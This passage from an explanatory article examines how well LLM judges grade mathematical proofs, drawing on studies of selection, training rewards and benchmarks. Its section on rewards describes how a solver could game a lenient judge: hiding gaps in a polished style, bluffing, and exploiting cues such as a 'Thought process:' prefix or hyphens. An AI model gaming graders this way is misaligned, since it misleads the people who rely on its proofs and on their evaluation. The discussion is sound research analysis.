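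p = q × (share of the judge's passes that experts pass) + (1 − q) × (share of the judge's failures that experts pass)

This needs no assumption about other solvers. On a set like QEDBench, where experts pass 67.7% of proofs, the same precision takes about 350 expert marks without a judge, 310 with Maverick and 240 with GPT-5.2 Pro. A good judge therefore reduces the experts' work by about a third, which is useful but much less than one might expect from a judge that agrees with experts on four proofs in five.

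### Choosing the best of several attempts

Selection demands more of a judge than ranking does. In best-of-n selection, a system writes n proofs of the same theorem, a judge marks them, and the system submits the proof with the highest mark.

Take a judge that only passes or fails, and a system that submits any proof it passes. Once at least one attempt has passed, the chance that the submitted proof is sound is

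(1 − H)p / q

which doesn't depend on n. If a solver's attempts are sound 25% of the time, selection by a judge with GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates raises that to 44%, and selection by one with Maverick's raises it to 30%. Further attempts don't help. Yet if the attempts are independent, eight of them include at least one sound proof 90% of the time, so most of what the solver achieved goes to waste.

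A finer scale doesn't necessarily help either. With more attempts, it becomes more likely that one contains an error the judge can't detect and gets full marks.

The Open Proof Corpus tested selection with human marks. Dekoninck and colleagues built the corpus over four weeks from 5,062 proofs by six models, covering 1,010 problems. They chose competitions that the models would solve about half the time, moving to harder ones when the models did too well, and 43% of the proofs turned out to be correct. One part of the corpus, with 152 hard problems, was for best-of-n selection. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs of each problem and then chose among its own proofs in four ways:

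- calling each proof correct or incorrect and taking any correct one
- marking each proof from 0 to 7 and taking the highest
- comparing proofs in pairs in a knockout tournament
- comparing them in a longer tournament, then computing a rating for each proof from its wins and losses

Human graders judged whether the chosen proofs were right without the o4-mini summaries of possible errors that they used elsewhere, so that the selecting model couldn't influence them. The standard methods raised accuracy from 26% to 36%, and the best tournament raised it to 47%. On the 60 problems where graders had marked all eight proofs, the two methods that mark each proof separately stopped improving after about five attempts, as expected from the formula, while the tournaments kept improving.

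Models often judge their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs, which makes it harder for them to select the best of their own. Dekoninck and colleagues found that o4-mini judged its own proofs correctly 81.3% of the time and other models' proofs 83.1% to 86.9% of the time. For o3, the figures were 76.9% and 84.8% to 87.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also less accurate on its own proofs, but Qwen3-235B was most accurate on its own.

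Tournaments have not done better in every study. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) compared them with separate marking on the 60 problems from the corpus and on 29 others with 16 proofs each. (The lead author is not the Mahdavi who led the work on RefGrader.) The study used two open models, repeated every run eight times and gave each proof 32 separate judgments. Neither method was consistently better. Marking out of 7 was no better than pass or fail at finding a correct proof, though it was better at finding the least bad one when all were wrong. Showing the judge a reference proof or rubric didn't improve selection either. With only 29 problems, one problem changes the accuracy by more than three points, so small differences in either study could easily be chance.

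Mahdavi and colleagues combined the two methods to handle large numbers of attempts. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-OSS-120B wrote 256 proofs of a single 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad problem at the edge of its ability, reduced them to 16 in a knockout, and then judged each remaining proof 32 times. Selecting a proof this way takes about 750 calls to the model, compared with more than 8,000 for judging every proof 32 times. The system submitted a correct proof in half of its runs, but never did so without the extra attempts and judgments.

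To reduce its own marking, the same team also tried using GPT-5 as the judge. It tested GPT-5 on 48 proofs by GPT-OSS-120B of problems 5 and 6, which looked the hardest of those remaining. Some of these proofs had already won a selection process. All 48 were wrong, but GPT-5 passed seven. Giving it a correct solution or taking a majority vote of five judgments didn't fix this, even though GPT-5 is much stronger than GPT-OSS-120B.

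Seven in 48 is a leniency rate of about 15%, far below the rates on QEDBench. But there were 24 proofs of each problem. If all 24 are flawed and each has an independent 15% chance of passing, at least one will pass about 98% of the time, so a judge that grades 85% of the proofs correctly would still almost always accept a false solution to an unsolved problem.

Son and colleagues tested a way to select solutions without asking a judge whether they are correct. They show a model a candidate solution and ask it to solve related problems with known answers. The candidate should help only if its method is sound, not merely plausible. On their research-level problems, where about half of the candidates were correct, GPT-OSS-120B's top choice was right 67.2% of the time when it acted as an ordinary judge and 76.3% of the time with this method. The other three models improved by between 2 and 14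 points. The ordinary judges repeated their judgments enough times to match the new method's computation, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

The new method was also much better at recognizing terse human solutions. It ranked the mathematician's own solution above the average wrong one on 83% of the problems, compared with 49% when GPT-OSS-120B was the judge. But the method requires someone to write the related problems and know their answers. Son and colleagues paid the mathematicians about $600 for each package of a main problem, its variants and their solutions.

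### When the judge's mark becomes the reward

Unlike selection, training changes the solver itself. In reinforcement learning, the solver attempts many problems, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to produce whatever earned higher rewards. Software can supply the reward for problems with a final answer. For proofs in prose, an LLM judge is a cheaper substitute for expert graders.

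Uniform leniency would do limited harm here. The expected reward, q, still rises with p, so sound proofs still get a higher reward than flawed ones, though by a smaller margin. Leniency that depends on how the solver writes is more dangerous. For example, a hypothetical solver can write hard proofs in a careful style that leaves gaps visible or a polished style that hides them. The judge passes 90% of sound proofs in either style.

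| Style | Sound proofs | Flawed proofs that the judge passes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Polished | 5% | 60% | 0.62 |

Training would push the solver towards the polished style, which earns more than three times the reward of the careful style with half as many sound proofs. The judge's pass rate would rise throughout, so anyone using the same judge to track progress would see steady improvement. If the judge passed 38% of flawed proofs in both styles, the careful style would earn slightly more than the polished one.

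A lenient judge also rewards bluffing. A solver that admits it can't prove a theorem gets no reward, while one that bluffs gets rewarded whenever the judge is fooled. Models already bluff often. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues found only 114 in which the model said it couldn't solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those. They didn't investigate what caused this, so it isn't evidence that LLM judges are responsible.

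Gonzalez and colleagues warn that a system that can write proofs but can't verify them "will optimize for persuasive mistakes". They also worry that a generous reward would reinforce proofs with the right form and one fatal gap. These are predictions, since QEDBench measured existing judges and solvers without training either.

Separate studies have measured some of the grader weaknesses that training could exploit. Gonzalez and colleagues cite *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that an opening such as "Thought process:" can be enough to get a false pass. They also cite work showing that process reward models, which score individual steps, often accept bad steps when the final answer looks right. A solver tries many variations during training, so it could plausibly find such weaknesses by accident.

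Human-marked training data can teach a judge similar shortcuts. Mahdavi and colleagues found that a very small classifier, which received a numerical summary of each problem and proof, matched the human verdict on 75.3% of the Open Proof Corpus's 292 test proofs. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 70.6%. They then tried a rule with no mathematics in it at all:

1. If the problem contains the word "triangle", fail the proof.
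2. Otherwise, if the proof contains three hyphens in a row, pass it.
3. Fail everything else.

The rule was right 65.1% of the time, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 61.4%. It works because models are bad at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, use hyphens to separate sections. Dekoninck and colleagues report that only 36% of the test proofs were correct. If so, failing every proof would score 64%, and the rule barely improves on that. The small classifier's result is harder to dismiss. If a judge that had learned the hyphen rule were used in training, it would reward the solver for using hyphens.

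Mahdavi and colleagues also trained a judge, rewarding Qwen3-30B whenever its verdict matched the human verdict in the corpus. They tested it on 204 proofs from 2025 competitions and on solutions to 19 final-answer problems. Half of those solutions had the right answer. Precision is the share of the work passed by the judge that was correct, and recall is the share of correct work that it passed.

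| | Proofs: precision | Proofs: recall | Final answers: precision | Final answers: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9% | 99.96% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| After training | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |

Training more than doubled the judge's precision on proofs, but its precision on final answers changed only slightly, within the noise. The judge became much stricter without getting noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its low recall is partly justified, because some solutions reach the right answer through bad arguments and should fail. But if the judge had learned to check the mathematics, wrong answers should have made up a smaller share of the solutions it passed, and that share did not noticeably fall.

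Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the trained judge learned to detect the style of incorrect proofs, such as missing justifications. A stricter prompt gave the same model a precision of 57.6% and a recall of 87.1% on proofs without any training, which supports their suspicion. A solver rewarded by the trained judge might learn to add justifications wherever the judge checks for them, whether or not they are valid.

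None of this shows what happens to a solver trained against an LLM judge. The decisive experiment would be to train one, have experts mark its proofs at intervals, and see whether their marks rose along with the judge's. In November 2025, Mahdavi and colleagues knew of no public work that had trained models to write proofs with LLM-based rewards, though that is almost a year old and probably out of date. The nearest examples they gave came from other kinds of writing. The developers of Kimi K2, for instance, had the model criticize its own answers against a rubric and learn from the result. Success there is weak evidence about proofs, because good prose is largely meant to win readers' approval, while a proof can win approval and still be false.

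### How proof benchmarks are marked

Some benchmarks now avoid judges by requiring formal proofs. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, publishes results from ProofBench, a benchmark of graduate-level problems run by Vals AI. (It is different from Ma and colleagues' ProofBench, a set of marked olympiad proofs.) Models must write their proofs in Lean 4, and the score is the share of problems whose proofs Lean's checker accepts, with no partial credit.

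The *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, a competition based on a project that the mathematician Terence Tao started, is equally strict. Models must determine whether one algebraic law implies another. For example, if x = x ∗ y holds for every x and y, then x = x ∗ x must hold too, because y can be x. In the first stage, models only had to answer yes or no. The second stage requires either a Lean proof that the implication holds or a small finite system in which the first law holds and the second fails. The rules explicitly exclude LLM judges. Each law is a single equation, so there is little risk of formalizing the wrong statement.

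*Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (Miranda, 2026), a reply to QEDBench, argues that all proof benchmarks should move to formal proofs. If a proof can be formalized, Lean can check it automatically, and a judge only has to decide whether the formal theorem is the one that was meant. Miranda concludes that benchmarks that grade prose proofs are measuring "the one thing we're about to stop needing".

Lean checks proofs automatically, but formalizing them takes work. Gonzalez and colleagues had considered using Lean and gave two reasons against it. First, the formal statement may be easier than the original problem. This risk matters for training too, since a solver rewarded by Lean could learn to choose easy statements, just as one rewarded by an LLM could learn to write convincing errors. Second, models still struggled to write Lean at this level, so the benchmark would have measured their skill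 with Lean more than their mathematics. This second objection may not last, and Miranda's argument gets stronger as models get better at Lean. The first objection is a version of Miranda's own point about what needs judging.

Researchers still rely on experts to mark proofs written in prose. QEDBench used expert marks for its 1,360 attempts and treats its best judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, only as a first filter for larger benchmarks. Mahdavi and colleagues used 204 human-graded competition proofs, mostly from MathArena. After GPT-5's seven false passes, they advised human verification when the stakes are high, especially on hard problems that models rarely solve.
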